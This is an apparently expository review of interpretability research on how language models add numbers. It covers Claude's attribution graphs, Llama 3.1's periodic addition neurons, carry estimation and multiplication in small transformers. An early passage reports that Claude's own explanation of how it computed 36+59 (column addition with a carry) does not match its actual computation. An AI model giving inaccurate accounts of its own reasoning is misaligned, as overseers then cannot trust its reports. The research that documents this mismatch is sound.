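Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to answer 36+59 in one word, then asked how it had arrived at 95. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also computed the attribution graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same rough estimates and lookup features as before.

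The reply partly matches the graph, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the final 5. The reply and the graph differ on the tens, where the reply describes a carry and the graph contains an estimate of the whole sum. The absence of a carry from the graph is weaker evidence than the presence of the other features, because the error nodes could in principle contain a carry. Still, the paths that the interventions confirmed do not follow the school method.

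Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Claude learning the two skills differently. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations in its training data, which usually describe column addition. It learned to compute sums because training strengthened whatever produced correct answers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that a model generates its explanation after the answer is already in the text, in further forward passes that need not use the states that produced the answer. A transcript can't show whether they did, because the explanation might depend on a cause that it never mentions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can make such explanations faithful, and whether a model can explain itself better than other models can.

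### The limits of attribution graphs

Attribution graphs gave the Anthropic team satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Addition is among the easiest cases to interpret, because the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 two-digit sums. Even so, they first mistook the "\_6 + \_9" feature for one that represents a sum ending in 5, because ordinary text examples did not make the difference clear.

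Every graph is missing some of the computation. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error nodes contain this remainder and influence other nodes, but the graph cannot show what they represent or what caused them. When Claude refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, the part of the graph covering the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

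The graphs also take the attention patterns as given. They can show that information about 36 reached the "=" sign, but not why the attention heads attended to 36. This matters little for a plain sum, where most of the interesting computation happens after the numbers arrive, but a lot for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph for that question traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how Claude had recognised 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through the features that produce them.

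The replacement model may also reach Claude's output through different computations. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. In the case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the change had the largest effect. The experiments on 36+59 therefore support the broad division into two paths better than any individual arrow in the attribution graph.

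Each graph covers a single prompt, which can make a general mechanism look like a collection of special cases. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested this on how GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier research had partly explained this behaviour by finding neurons that favour later years across a wide range of starting years. The transcoder recovered relevant features, but one contributed only when the starting year was 11, and another only for years between 6 and 14. Goodfire suspects that choosing features from several prompts would have given a cleaner picture. Claude's lookup features, which form an addition table with a separate feature for each pair of digits, may likewise partly reflect how the transcoder divides up a smoother computation.

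## Adding months and weekdays in Llama 3.1

Calendar questions are a good test of whether the shape of a representation reveals the computation. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It does this even though it stores months on a circle of twelve, where it could instead turn half a circle from August to February, much as small networks do modular addition. The neurons it uses for this addition also handle plain sums like 36+59, and they perform much of the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

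### The circle of months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several language models represent months and weekdays as points on circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B calendar questions and changed the model's state at the token for the month or day. They moved the state to the position of another month or day on the circle and set its other directions to their average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. The researchers called the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

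The experiment shows that the model uses the circle to identify the month in the question, but not that it adds by turning along the circle. If the model instead converts August to 8, moving the point from August to October changes the 8 to a 10, and the answer becomes April, just as it would with turning. The interventions lost their effect around layers 15 to 17, when the model copies the month to the last token, so they acted before the addition. GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 10 of 144 month questions correctly.

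The circle may not be a continuous scale. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama 3.1-8B's state around the weekday circle at a constant speed in layer 2. The model's later states hardly changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between. Points between weekdays don't seem to represent the time of day, which would be their most obvious meaning. Time of day shifted the state along the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart, and moving the state along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The weekdays therefore behave like seven labels that happen to form a circle. A model could still rotate from one label to another, because adding whole days doesn't require points in between.

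### Distributed alignment search

To find where Llama combines the month with the offset (the number of months to add), Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). With this method, researchers can set up interchange interventions without knowing in advance which directions in the residual stream to swap.

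1. The researchers write down an algorithm with named variables. Here the variables are the starting month, the offset and the answer.

2. They choose a variable, a layer and a token position, and pair up prompts. Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April and the other prompt for six months after October. Swapping in the other prompt's starting month should produce December, two months after October. Swapping in its offset should produce October, and swapping in its answer should produce April.

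3. They learn a small set of directions, *R*, for which the swap has the predicted effect. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training minimises

$$\mathrm{CrossEntropy}\big(N_{R\leftarrow N(c)}(o),\ A_{V\leftarrow A(c)}(o)\big)$$

Here *o* is the original prompt, *c* the other prompt, *N* the network, *A* the algorithm and *V* the chosen variable. The first term is the network's output after the swap, and the second is the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

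4. They repeat the swap on pairs that were not in the training set. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

The swap is the same one Juan and colleagues used on Gemma 4. It replaces the coordinates along *R* with those from the other prompt and leaves everything else unchanged. Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs for each task and tested on 512, using only prompts that Llama answers correctly.

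The method does not determine how many directions to use. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces the manual search for this number with a learned mask, but Feucht and colleagues searched by hand. They tried up to 8 directions out of 4,096 for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and plain sums. They kept the number that scored best on the test pairs, which slightly inflates the scores.

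A high score also doesn't guarantee that the directions hold the variable as a single quantity. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports a perfect match for a variable that recorded whether one word implies another, but the representation turned out to consist of separate parts for each word's identity. Similarly, directions that seem to encode "February" might instead encode "August" and "six" separately.

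### The addition at layer 18

The results suggest that the MLP in layer 18 computes the answer at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the accuracy of swaps for the two inputs just before this MLP and for the answer just after it.

| Task | Starting point or first number | Offset or second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
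| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP, swapping only the starting month mostly stops working, and its accuracy drops by about 80 percentage points. If the model still stored August and six separately, the swap should still work. The MLP therefore seems to merge the two inputs into a new representation.

The evidence is less clear for plain sums, where swapping a single number worked less than two thirds of the time even before the MLP. Either Llama has already begun to combine the numbers by then, or it stores them in a form that this method cannot separate.

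Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circle of twelve at the last token. They could not reliably find it before layers 22 to 25, although the answer is available from layer 18. They searched only the five directions in which the states vary most, so they could have missed a fainter circle. Near the output, the circle does affect the answer. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved Llama's state along the circle at layer 28, and the answer passed through the months in order. When they moved the state in a straight line between two months, the answer jumped between months that are not neighbours. So Llama has a circle of months before the addition and another after it, but apparently doesn't use one to add.

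### Swapping between sums and months

If Llama computes 14 before answering "February", then copying its state after "6+8=" into a question about months should make it answer "February", whatever month the question asked for. Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the answer coordinates from plain sums into calendar questions at layer 18. For months, the model gave the predicted answer about as often as it answers such questions correctly without intervention. Accuracy was at least 40% in all three calendar tasks.

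They then copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. The predicted answer was now 14. The model gave that number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114. The swap never made the model more likely to name a month.

These swaps are the best evidence against the idea that Llama adds months by rotating around a circle of twelve. When Feucht and colleagues copied the states for sums of 3 and 15 into plain addition problems, the model answered 3 for one and 15 for the other. A circle of twelve would put both sums at the same point, since both lead to March. The extra 100 also makes sense if Llama encodes the sum on base-10 circles. The periods they found all divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a point on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't determine the hundreds digit because calendar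 questions never need it.

The swaps also show where some wrong answers come from. For example, Llama gets the month that is twenty months after October wrong. The answer is June, because 10+20=30, and 30 months is two years plus six months. Feucht and colleagues copied the model's state from months questions it had answered wrongly into plain sums. In 63% of cases, the model then gave the correct sum for the months question, so it had added correctly and then named the wrong month.

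Llama answered every months question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 68% when it was between 13 and 24, and 31% when it was above 24. Feucht and colleagues regard this as further evidence against turning, since a circle has no beginning or end. This evidence is weaker than the swaps, because Llama 3 8B answered 143 of Engels and colleagues' 144 months questions correctly, and more than half of those go past December. Engels and colleagues worded the questions differently and compared only the scores the model gave to the twelve months, so the difficulty with larger sums may depend partly on the test.

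Weekdays fit the account less neatly because it is unclear which number Llama assigns to each day. The swaps worked best with Monday as 5, but a later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. On a circle with period 10, these two numberings match only for Saturday and Sunday. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how Llama numbers the weekdays.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Given the residual stream *h*, each neuron in Llama's gated MLPs computes

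$$\text{output}_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h)\,d_i$$

The neuron multiplies two values, one computed with the gate weights *g* and the other with the up weights *u*, and *d* is its output vector. SiLU is a smooth function that passes on large positive values and suppresses negative ones.

Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 that write to the directions they had found for the answer. For each neuron they computed how much of its output vector lies in those directions:

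$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^\top d_i\rVert}{\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

With a score threshold of 0.4, chosen by eye, only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, qualified for plain sums. The same threshold gave 26 neurons for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays, and all but one of these were among the 28.

As the sum increases, each of these neurons' average activation rises and falls with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, although the researchers did not select the neurons for being periodic. Each neuron also writes mainly to the pair of directions that encodes the sum with the same period. Separate probes had identified these directions. The periods suit base ten, and they do not include 7, 12 or 24, which would suit the calendar.

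Some neurons use their gate weights for one input and their up weights for the other. In the hours task, the gate of neuron 8887 responds when the starting time is a multiple of five, such as 15:00. Its up weights respond when the offset is one more than a multiple of five, such as 6 or 11. The product of the two responses is large when both conditions hold, in which case the sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, as in 15+6=21. This neuron resembles a lookup feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, except that it combines remainders instead of final digits.

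It is also the kind of multiplication the Clock algorithm needs, although other neurons with the same period would still have to cancel the unwanted wave in *a*−*b*. Feucht and colleagues show that the neurons' outputs add up to roughly the right position on each circle, but do not derive this from the weights. By their criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs this way in the hours task ("six hours after 15:00"). In plain sums such as 36+59, both readings of all 28 neurons respond to both numbers, so the multiplication is harder to see.

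### How the period-10 neurons settle a digit

For example, a prompt might ask what time it will be four hours after 18:00. On the circle with period 10, 18 sits at 288° and 4 at 144°. These angles add up to 432°, which is a full turn plus 72°, and every number ending in 2 sits at 72°. Each period-10 neuron contributes an arrow on this circle. The neuron's output weights fix the line the arrow lies on, and its activation determines the arrow's length and which way it points along that line. The sum of the arrows points to about 72°.

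The tens digit does not affect these neurons. Neuron 8409 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 as to seven months after June, and it also responds to seventeen hours after 16:00.

The neurons with other periods have to determine the rest of the number. For 18+4, the circle with period 20 distinguishes 22 from 12 but not from 2, because 2 and 22 fall at the same point on it. The neurons with periods of 50 and 100 were almost inactive on this prompt, so something outside the 28 neurons must help Llama output 22:00 rather than 02:00.

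### Removing the neurons

Feucht and colleagues tested the importance of the 28 neurons in layer 18 by setting their activations to zero. In a separate test, they set the activations of all the other neurons in that layer to zero instead. The table covers calendar questions with offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
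| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Accuracy on plain sums fell from 95% to 24% without the 28 neurons, but only to 86% when they were the only neurons left in the layer. These neurons therefore account for most of the layer's contribution to addition, but the model doesn't depend on them entirely, since it still solved almost a quarter of the sums without them. Accuracy dropped similarly on questions worded in other ways, though the model was much less accurate on some of these even with all its neurons in place.

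Removing only the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours, whose numbers have the opposite parity. This supports the idea that the model uses the fast circles to distinguish neighbouring numbers.

When only the 28 neurons remained, most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers. Feucht and colleagues suspect their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods, which would also help explain the choice between 22:00 and 02:00.

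Their steering experiment leaves another gap. They used the probes to move the sum to a chosen number on all the relevant circles at once. For "four months after March", they could replace the sum 7 with 6, which should change the model's answer from July to June. They had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size for this to work, and even then it largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire, the company where much of the team works, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. A signal ten times stronger than normal may override other information that the model would ordinarily use. The swaps between sums and months are better evidence because they use states at their natural strength, but they move all of the answer directions, not just the circles.

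Feucht and colleagues also did not study how Llama converts 14 to February, although many of its mistakes seem to arise in that step. They examined only Llama 3.1-8B, so other models may add differently.

### A shared number in Gemma 4

In October 2026, Juan and colleagues published a related comparison, asking whether Gemma 4 12B represents 52 the same way when it comes from 17+35 in text and from 91−39 in an image. They ran distributed alignment search separately for addition and subtraction in each format, then tested whether the directions from one condition worked in another.

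Directions learned from one operation recovered an average of 77% of the effect in the other operation when the format stayed the same. When the operation stayed the same but the format changed between text and images, they recovered only 53%. Applying one rotation and one scaling factor raised this to 91%. Gemma's representations of numbers are therefore arranged in much the same way in both formats but oriented differently, and the differences between them are about a third smaller for images than for text.

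The similarity could exist only because the model is about to write the same digit. To check this, Juan and colleagues separated out 13 directions, of the 22, that have no direct effect on the digits' scores. After they aligned two conditions along these 13 directions, the nearest match was the right number in 75.5% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 candidates. They found the same overall pattern in Ministral-3-14B.

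This extends the idea of a shared representation of number beyond Llama, but not the base-10 circles. When Juan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1-8B along such circles, the intended number became the top prediction in 52% of cases. In Gemma 4 the rate was about 5%, near chance. They studied Gemma at layer 43 of 48, where the answer is already present, so their results do not show whether Gemma has a shared set of addition neurons.

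### One mechanism in two vocabularies

Kantamneni and Tegmark contrast their account with the claim by Nikankin and colleagues that models use heuristics instead of a definite algorithm. The 28 neurons fit both descriptions. Neuron 10297, for example, is active when the model adds an even number and an odd number. This can be described as the heuristic "the result is odd" or as a wave with period 2, as in the helix account. The circle with period 10 is likewise hard to distinguish from the circle that Levy and Geva propose for the last digit.

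It is easy to translate between the two vocabularies. Suppose a neuron's activation follows a wave with period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10}$$

A sum *s* of 95 gives the full value of 1, sums of 94 and 96 give 0.81, and sums of 93 and 97 give 0.31. Anyone who looks only at the strongest activations will see the rule "the result ends in 5". Nikankin and colleagues' program does roughly this, because it matches a neuron to a rule by the problems on which the neuron scores highest. Its labels therefore can't be used to distinguish a rule from a wave. The top of a slower wave would look like a range, such as sums between 90 and 99.

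The two accounts may also emphasise different stages of the same process. Nikankin and colleagues studied neurons from layer 16 onwards. In Llama 3 8B, Naganna and colleagues could first read the answer with more than 50% accuracy at layer 19, whether the problem was in symbols, words or code. Many of the heuristic neurons therefore probably respond to a sum the model has already computed, while the 28 neurons in layer 18 help to explain how the model computed it. None of these studies checked whether the 28 are among the heuristic neurons, though this would be simple to check within one model.

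Some disagreements would remain even if the neurons turned out to be the same. Under the wave description, a neuron for sums ending in 5 should also respond fairly strongly to 94 and 96, but under the rule description it should not. Researchers could fit both descriptions to half of the sums and see which better predicts the neuron's activations on the other half.

The accounts also differ on how neurons work together. If the neurons of one period contribute arrows that must be added together, removing one neuron should turn the total towards a particular neighbouring position. The mistakes should then favour certain wrong digits, which researchers could calculate in advance from the neuron's output weights. If the neurons are instead independent rules, removing one should mainly weaken the answers that fit its rule. The experiment on the two period-2 neurons cannot decide between these predictions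 because their circle has only two positions.

For layer 18 of Llama 3.1, the circles currently give a shorter description than the list of heuristics, since six periods and one operation cover all 28 neurons. It is less clear that they can replace the list in later layers or other models, because some of Claude's features do not reduce simply to waves and Gemma 4 depends much less on the circles.

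## Long numbers, carries and wrong answers

Llama 3.1 can write the answer to 36+59 as a single token, and the explanations of how it does this involve no carry. The helix avoids carries because its period-100 circle gives each number below 100 its own point, but this cannot work for long numbers. On a circle that held every number of up to ten digits, neighbouring numbers would be 0.000000036° apart instead of 3.6°, far too close to distinguish.

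A long answer also takes several tokens, and the model writes them from left to right, whereas carries move from right to left. In 147+255, the units add up to 12, so a 1 is carried to the tens. The tens then add up to 4+5+1=10, so another 1 is carried to the hundreds. The answer is 402, and a model that writes one digit at a time has to account for the units before it writes the 4. Models whose tokens hold three digits face the same problem once an answer needs two tokens.

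### Small transformers that carry correctly

Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 small transformers to add, subtract or do both with numbers of 5 to 15 digits in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024). An earlier one-layer model had reached 99% accuracy but failed when a carry passed through several columns, as in 555+446, which it answered with 0901 instead of 1001. The first of the new models had the same weakness. Such carries are rare in random sums, so the researchers altered 60% of the training data to include more hard cases, often by making the digits in a column add up to 9.

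Of the 46 models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes on a million test questions, an accuracy of over 99.999%. The models cannot have memorised the answers, because there are ten billion five-digit additions and each training run used at most four million examples.

From the models' internal states, Quirke and colleagues derived an algorithm that works from left to right. It first sorts each column *n*, with digits *D* and *D′*, into one of three classes:

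$$ST_n = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \le 8 \\ U & \text{if } D_n + D'_n = 9 \\ 1 & \text{if } D_n + D'_n \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

A 0 means the column produces no carry, a 1 means it does, and *U* means the answer depends on the column to its right. The units column has nothing to its right, so a sum of 9 there counts as 0. The algorithm then combines neighbouring columns. If the left column is 0 or 1, that is the result. If it is *U*, the result is the value of the right column.

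In 147+255, the tens column is *U* and the units column is 1, so they combine to 1 and the hundreds digit is 1+2+1=4. The model can start with the leftmost columns because an uncertain result stays uncertain until a later column resolves it. Subtraction works the same way with borrows instead of carries, and a column is uncertain when its two digits are equal.

To check the algorithm, the researchers searched each model for attention heads and MLPs that could carry out its steps. A candidate had to attend to the right digits, act in the right order and affect the answer when removed. All 27 accurate models that could add had components for every step, although different heads carried out the same step in different models. One five-digit model had 152 components, counting each head or MLP separately at each token position. When the researchers kept only the 48 relevant ones and set the others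 to their average, the model retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random components.

The strongest evidence comes from patching experiments on four models. Swapping only the carry that determines a given digit changed that digit and no others, while comparable swaps that left the carry the same did not change it. Moving the carry signal gradually from one value to the other made the output change abruptly at a threshold.

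The models don't follow the algorithm exactly. The algorithm settles every carry by the "=" sign, but probes could read the settled carry only when the model was about to use it, with a delay of two or three tokens. The search also missed some components, because others compensate when any one of them is removed. In a six-digit model that did both addition and subtraction, the components the search found preserved only about half of the accuracy on subtractions with positive answers. Restoring roughly ten of the missed components raised this to at least 94%. Quirke and colleagues also could not show that any single head selects the column that decides a carry, and they do not claim that large language models add this way.

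### One digit of lookahead

General language models seem to sort columns into the same three classes, but they often fail to determine whether the uncertain ones produce a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that a model writing one digit of a sum uses only the next column to predict the carry. If that column adds up to 8 or less, the model predicts no carry, and if it adds up to 10 or more, it predicts a carry. If the column adds up to 9, the model has to guess.

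They calculated that this rule would get the first digit of a three-digit answer right 97.4% of the time. Gemma-7B scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral-7B scored 94.6% and 97.5%. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. The most common sum of two random digits is 9, which occurs one time in ten, so the rule should be right about 95% of the time. Gemma does better than that, so it probably has some information about the units as well.

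The location of the errors is better evidence for limited lookahead. Baeumel and colleagues gave Gemma and Mistral five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. The models did well on sums like 252+163, where the tens column produces a carry by itself, but poorly on sums like 246+155 and 256+142, where the tens digits add up to 9. Since 256+142 involves no carry at all, a general difficulty with carries would not predict errors on sums like it.

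Llama 3 8B showed the same weakness on six-digit numbers, which it splits into two tokens of three digits. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for sums like 111,382+111,634, where a carry from the tens has to pass through the hundreds. It did much better when the hundreds column produced the carry on its own. Llama works out three digits at once for its first token, but it seems to use only the hundreds digits to predict the carry into them.

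### Separate circuits for each digit

If a model handles columns separately, it should be possible to change one digit of an answer without affecting the others. *Modular Arithmetic* tested this in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which both write a three-digit answer as one token. The researchers looked for neurons whose activation depended on the digits in one column. For example, they assigned a neuron to the units circuit if it responded similarly to all sums with 7+1 in the units column and differently to other sums.

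They then copied one circuit's activations from one sum into another. For example, they might copy the units circuit's activations from 261+512, which is 773, into 347+231, which is 578. If the circuit controls only the units digit, the answer should change from 578 to 573. The table shows how often the model's answer to an addition changed to exactly the predicted one.

| Model | Units changed | Tens changed | Hundreds changed |
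|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates are far above chance, since each prediction is a specific number that answers neither sum. But the circuits are large, and swapping them has imprecise effects. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the neurons in each layer examined belonged to one of the three circuits, and the researchers reported results for whichever selection threshold worked best. When they swapped the units circuit, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability. The predicted answer gained only 31 of these, other mixtures of the two answers gained 18, and the remaining 30 went to outputs that fit neither sum.

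The main experiments used only sums without carries. In another test, the researchers copied the units circuit from 347+415, where the units add to 12, into 347+231. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the last digit changed but the 1 was not carried into the tens. Llama must therefore handle carries largely outside the units circuit, and the experiment doesn't show where.

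Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for carries with probes at each layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Yan describes four stages:

1. By about layer 14, probes could distinguish the forms *a*+*b*, *b*+*a* and *a*+*a*.
2. Between layers 14 and 19, the carries and the sum became readable.
3. In the deeper layers, probes could identify each digit of the answer, with high accuracy after about layer 28.
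4. The correct token first became the model's top prediction between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30.

This order may partly reflect how hard each probe's task was. The probes for the sum distinguished between ten neighbouring results, such as 500 to 509, so in effect they already read the last digit by layer 19. Probes can also read the carry, but this doesn't show that Llama computes it, because a probe could compute the carry from the digits being added. Yan did not intervene on the model, so the study shows when information becomes available but not whether later layers use it.

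### A continuous estimate of the carry

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proposed that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. They gave Qwen3-4B, which writes numbers digit by digit, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. With three numbers, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2. The model got about 28% of the answers in their test set completely right, and 93% of the wrong digits they analysed were off by one. They stopped each answer at its first mistake, so the digits before every error they studied were correct.

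Their central quantity is the carry potential, the total of all columns to the right, scaled by their place value:

$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}$$

Here *r* is the sum of the digits in one column and *j* is the number of places to the right of position *p*. In 123+392+136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so adding the carry makes the first digit of the answer 6.

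An exact potential always gives the correct carry, however long the cascade. Wen and colleagues suppose that the model's estimate is slightly off, by an error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The model then writes a wrong digit when this error pushes the estimate past a whole number:

$$P(\text{error} \mid \Phi) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

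In this formula δ is the fractional part of Φ, and *Q*(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The best fit to the model's errors was σ ≈ 0.05, which gives the following predictions:

| Carry potential | Correct carry | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 1 | Practically 0% |
| 1.90 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 1.95 | 1 | 15.9% |
| 1.98 | 1 | 34.5% |
| 2.02 | 2 | 34.5% |

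The predicted error rate is low when the potential is midway between whole numbers and rises steeply as it nears one. This curve explained 80% of the variation in the actual off-by-one errors (*R*² = 0.80). The fitted σ rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for five. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B gave similar curves, but the first and last digits of the answer did not fit the pattern.

"Noise" is a somewhat misleading name for σ, because the model always chose its most likely token and so should make the same mistake each time it gets the same sum. The parameter summarises the estimate's inaccuracy without explaining what causes it, and the researchers chose its value to fit the errors.

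The potential also explains why columns that add up to 9 are difficult. The potential for the hundreds is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02 in 147+255 and 0.98 in 256+142, both close to 1. In 36+59, the potential for the tens is 1.5, as far from a whole number as possible. The two accounts make different predictions for sums like 250+140 and 254+145. The tens digits add up to 9 in both, so the sums should be equally hard for a model that uses only one column, but 254+145 should be much harder for a model with a continuous estimate, because its potential is 0.99 rather than 0.90. A continuous estimate would also explain why Gemma did better than guessing.

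### What the interventions on Qwen3 add

The error curve depends only on the model's answers. To connect it to internal states, Wen and colleagues mapped the model's final-layer states in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The states formed ten clusters, one for each digit the model was about to write. States with the same column sum formed a thread through neighbouring clusters. For a column sum of 1, the thread ran from the digit 1 with no carry, through 2 with a carry of 1, to 3 with a carry of 2. Most errors occurred when the state lay in a gap between clusters.

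A flattened map can create patterns that the original data lack, but distances in the full 2,560-dimensional space showed the same ordering by carry potential. Probes could read the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy and the carry with 96.8%. These results show that the final layer contains the relevant quantities in an orderly arrangement, but not that the model computes its answer from them.

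Only the steering experiment changed the model's own state. The researchers took the direction from states where the model correctly wrote 4 after a carry of 1 to states where it correctly wrote 5 after a carry of 2, then pushed four example states along it. The two wrong answers became correct after pushes of 0.1 and 0.3, while the two correct answers became wrong only after pushes of 0.5. This matches the prediction that errors lie near a boundary. However, the direction leads from "about to write 4" to "about to write 5" in the last layer, so pushing along it would probably change the digit even if the model had never estimated a carry potential.

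In another experiment, the researchers used probes to correct the model's answers. One probe read the column sum and another estimated the carry potential. A program checked whether the model's digit fit the column sum with any carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential. If it did not, the program replaced it with the digit the probes implied. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, fixing 30% of the wrong digits and leaving 98% of the right ones unchanged.

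Wen and colleagues call this a causal validation of their account, but the program overrides the model's output without changing its computation, so the result is still evidence from probes. It is also modest evidence for their claim that the model often has the right estimate when it writes the wrong digit, since about 70% of the errors remained. Replacing one probe at a time with the true value, while allowing no margin around the estimated carry, was more informative. The true carry made 96.0% of digits correct, compared with only 90.5% for the true column sum, so most of the difficulty lies in the carry.

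The researchers also examined two of Quirke and colleagues' small transformers. The partly trained one had the same bathtub-shaped errors and continuous threads, while the fully trained one had more isolated clusters. Training on enough cascades may therefore turn a rough estimate of the carry into a sharp decision.

### Why small transformers fail at multiplication

An explanation of errors is most useful if it suggests how to prevent them. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares two transformers, each with two layers of four heads, on products of two four-digit numbers. One learned from questions and answers alone and got less than 1% of the products right. The other trained with implicit chain-of-thought, in which the training examples at first included the written working and the researchers removed a little more of it after each pass through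 the data until none was left. This model got 100% right.

The models read and wrote the units first, so they did not have to anticipate carries. Multiplication is still hard because the middle digits of the answer depend on many pairs of input digits. If *a* and *b* are the digits of the two numbers, each digit *c* of the answer comes from a running sum:

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10$$

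For 12×34, the running sum in the units is 2×4 = 8. In the tens it is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10, which gives a digit of 0 and a carry of 1. In the hundreds it is 1×3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

A probe read the running sum far more accurately from the successful model than from the failed one. The successful model's attention patterns suggest how it computes this sum. In the first layer, each head attends to a pair of digits and stores information about their product at an earlier token position. Heads in the second layer then collect the products needed for the next digit. The failed model learned the first two digits of the answer and the last, and eventually the third, but never the other four. A 12-layer model failed in the same way.

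Bai and colleagues inferred that ordinary training gives the model too little help in finding the running sum. They trained a new two-layer model without written working, but added a penalty whenever the running sum could not be read from two of its attention heads. It got 99% of the products right. This tests their diagnosis better than the probe alone, because they used the diagnosis to choose a change in training that worked. A control that rewarded some other intermediate quantity would make the test stronger, since any extra guidance might help. The remedy also requires someone to know the right intermediate quantity in advance, so it applies only to this task.

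*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication requires links between distant digits. It attributes the distance to writing the digits in a single line. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. The task is therefore not inherently difficult for neural networks. But language models read digits in a line, so the explanation of why these transformers fail can still be right.

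### Testing explanations on wrong answers

An explanation of how a model adds should predict which sums it gets wrong and what it writes instead, because correct answers alone rarely reveal the method. For example, 147+255 is 402, but a model that ignores the units when working out the hundreds digit should sometimes begin its answer with a 3, because the tens digits add to 9 and produce a carry only if the units do. A model that works out every carry should not make this mistake.

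Influential studies by Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nikankin and colleagues, and Feucht and colleagues used only correctly answered prompts to locate the components or directions involved in the mechanism.

This makes methodological sense because patching usually measures how far a saved state restores the correct answer. If the model got the original sum wrong, the saved state may not contain what is needed for the correct answer, so a small effect could mean either that the component is unimportant or that it was part of the mistake. Kantamneni and Tegmark give noise reduction as their reason. Nikankin and colleagues do too, and they also wanted a circuit containing only components responsible for correct answers.

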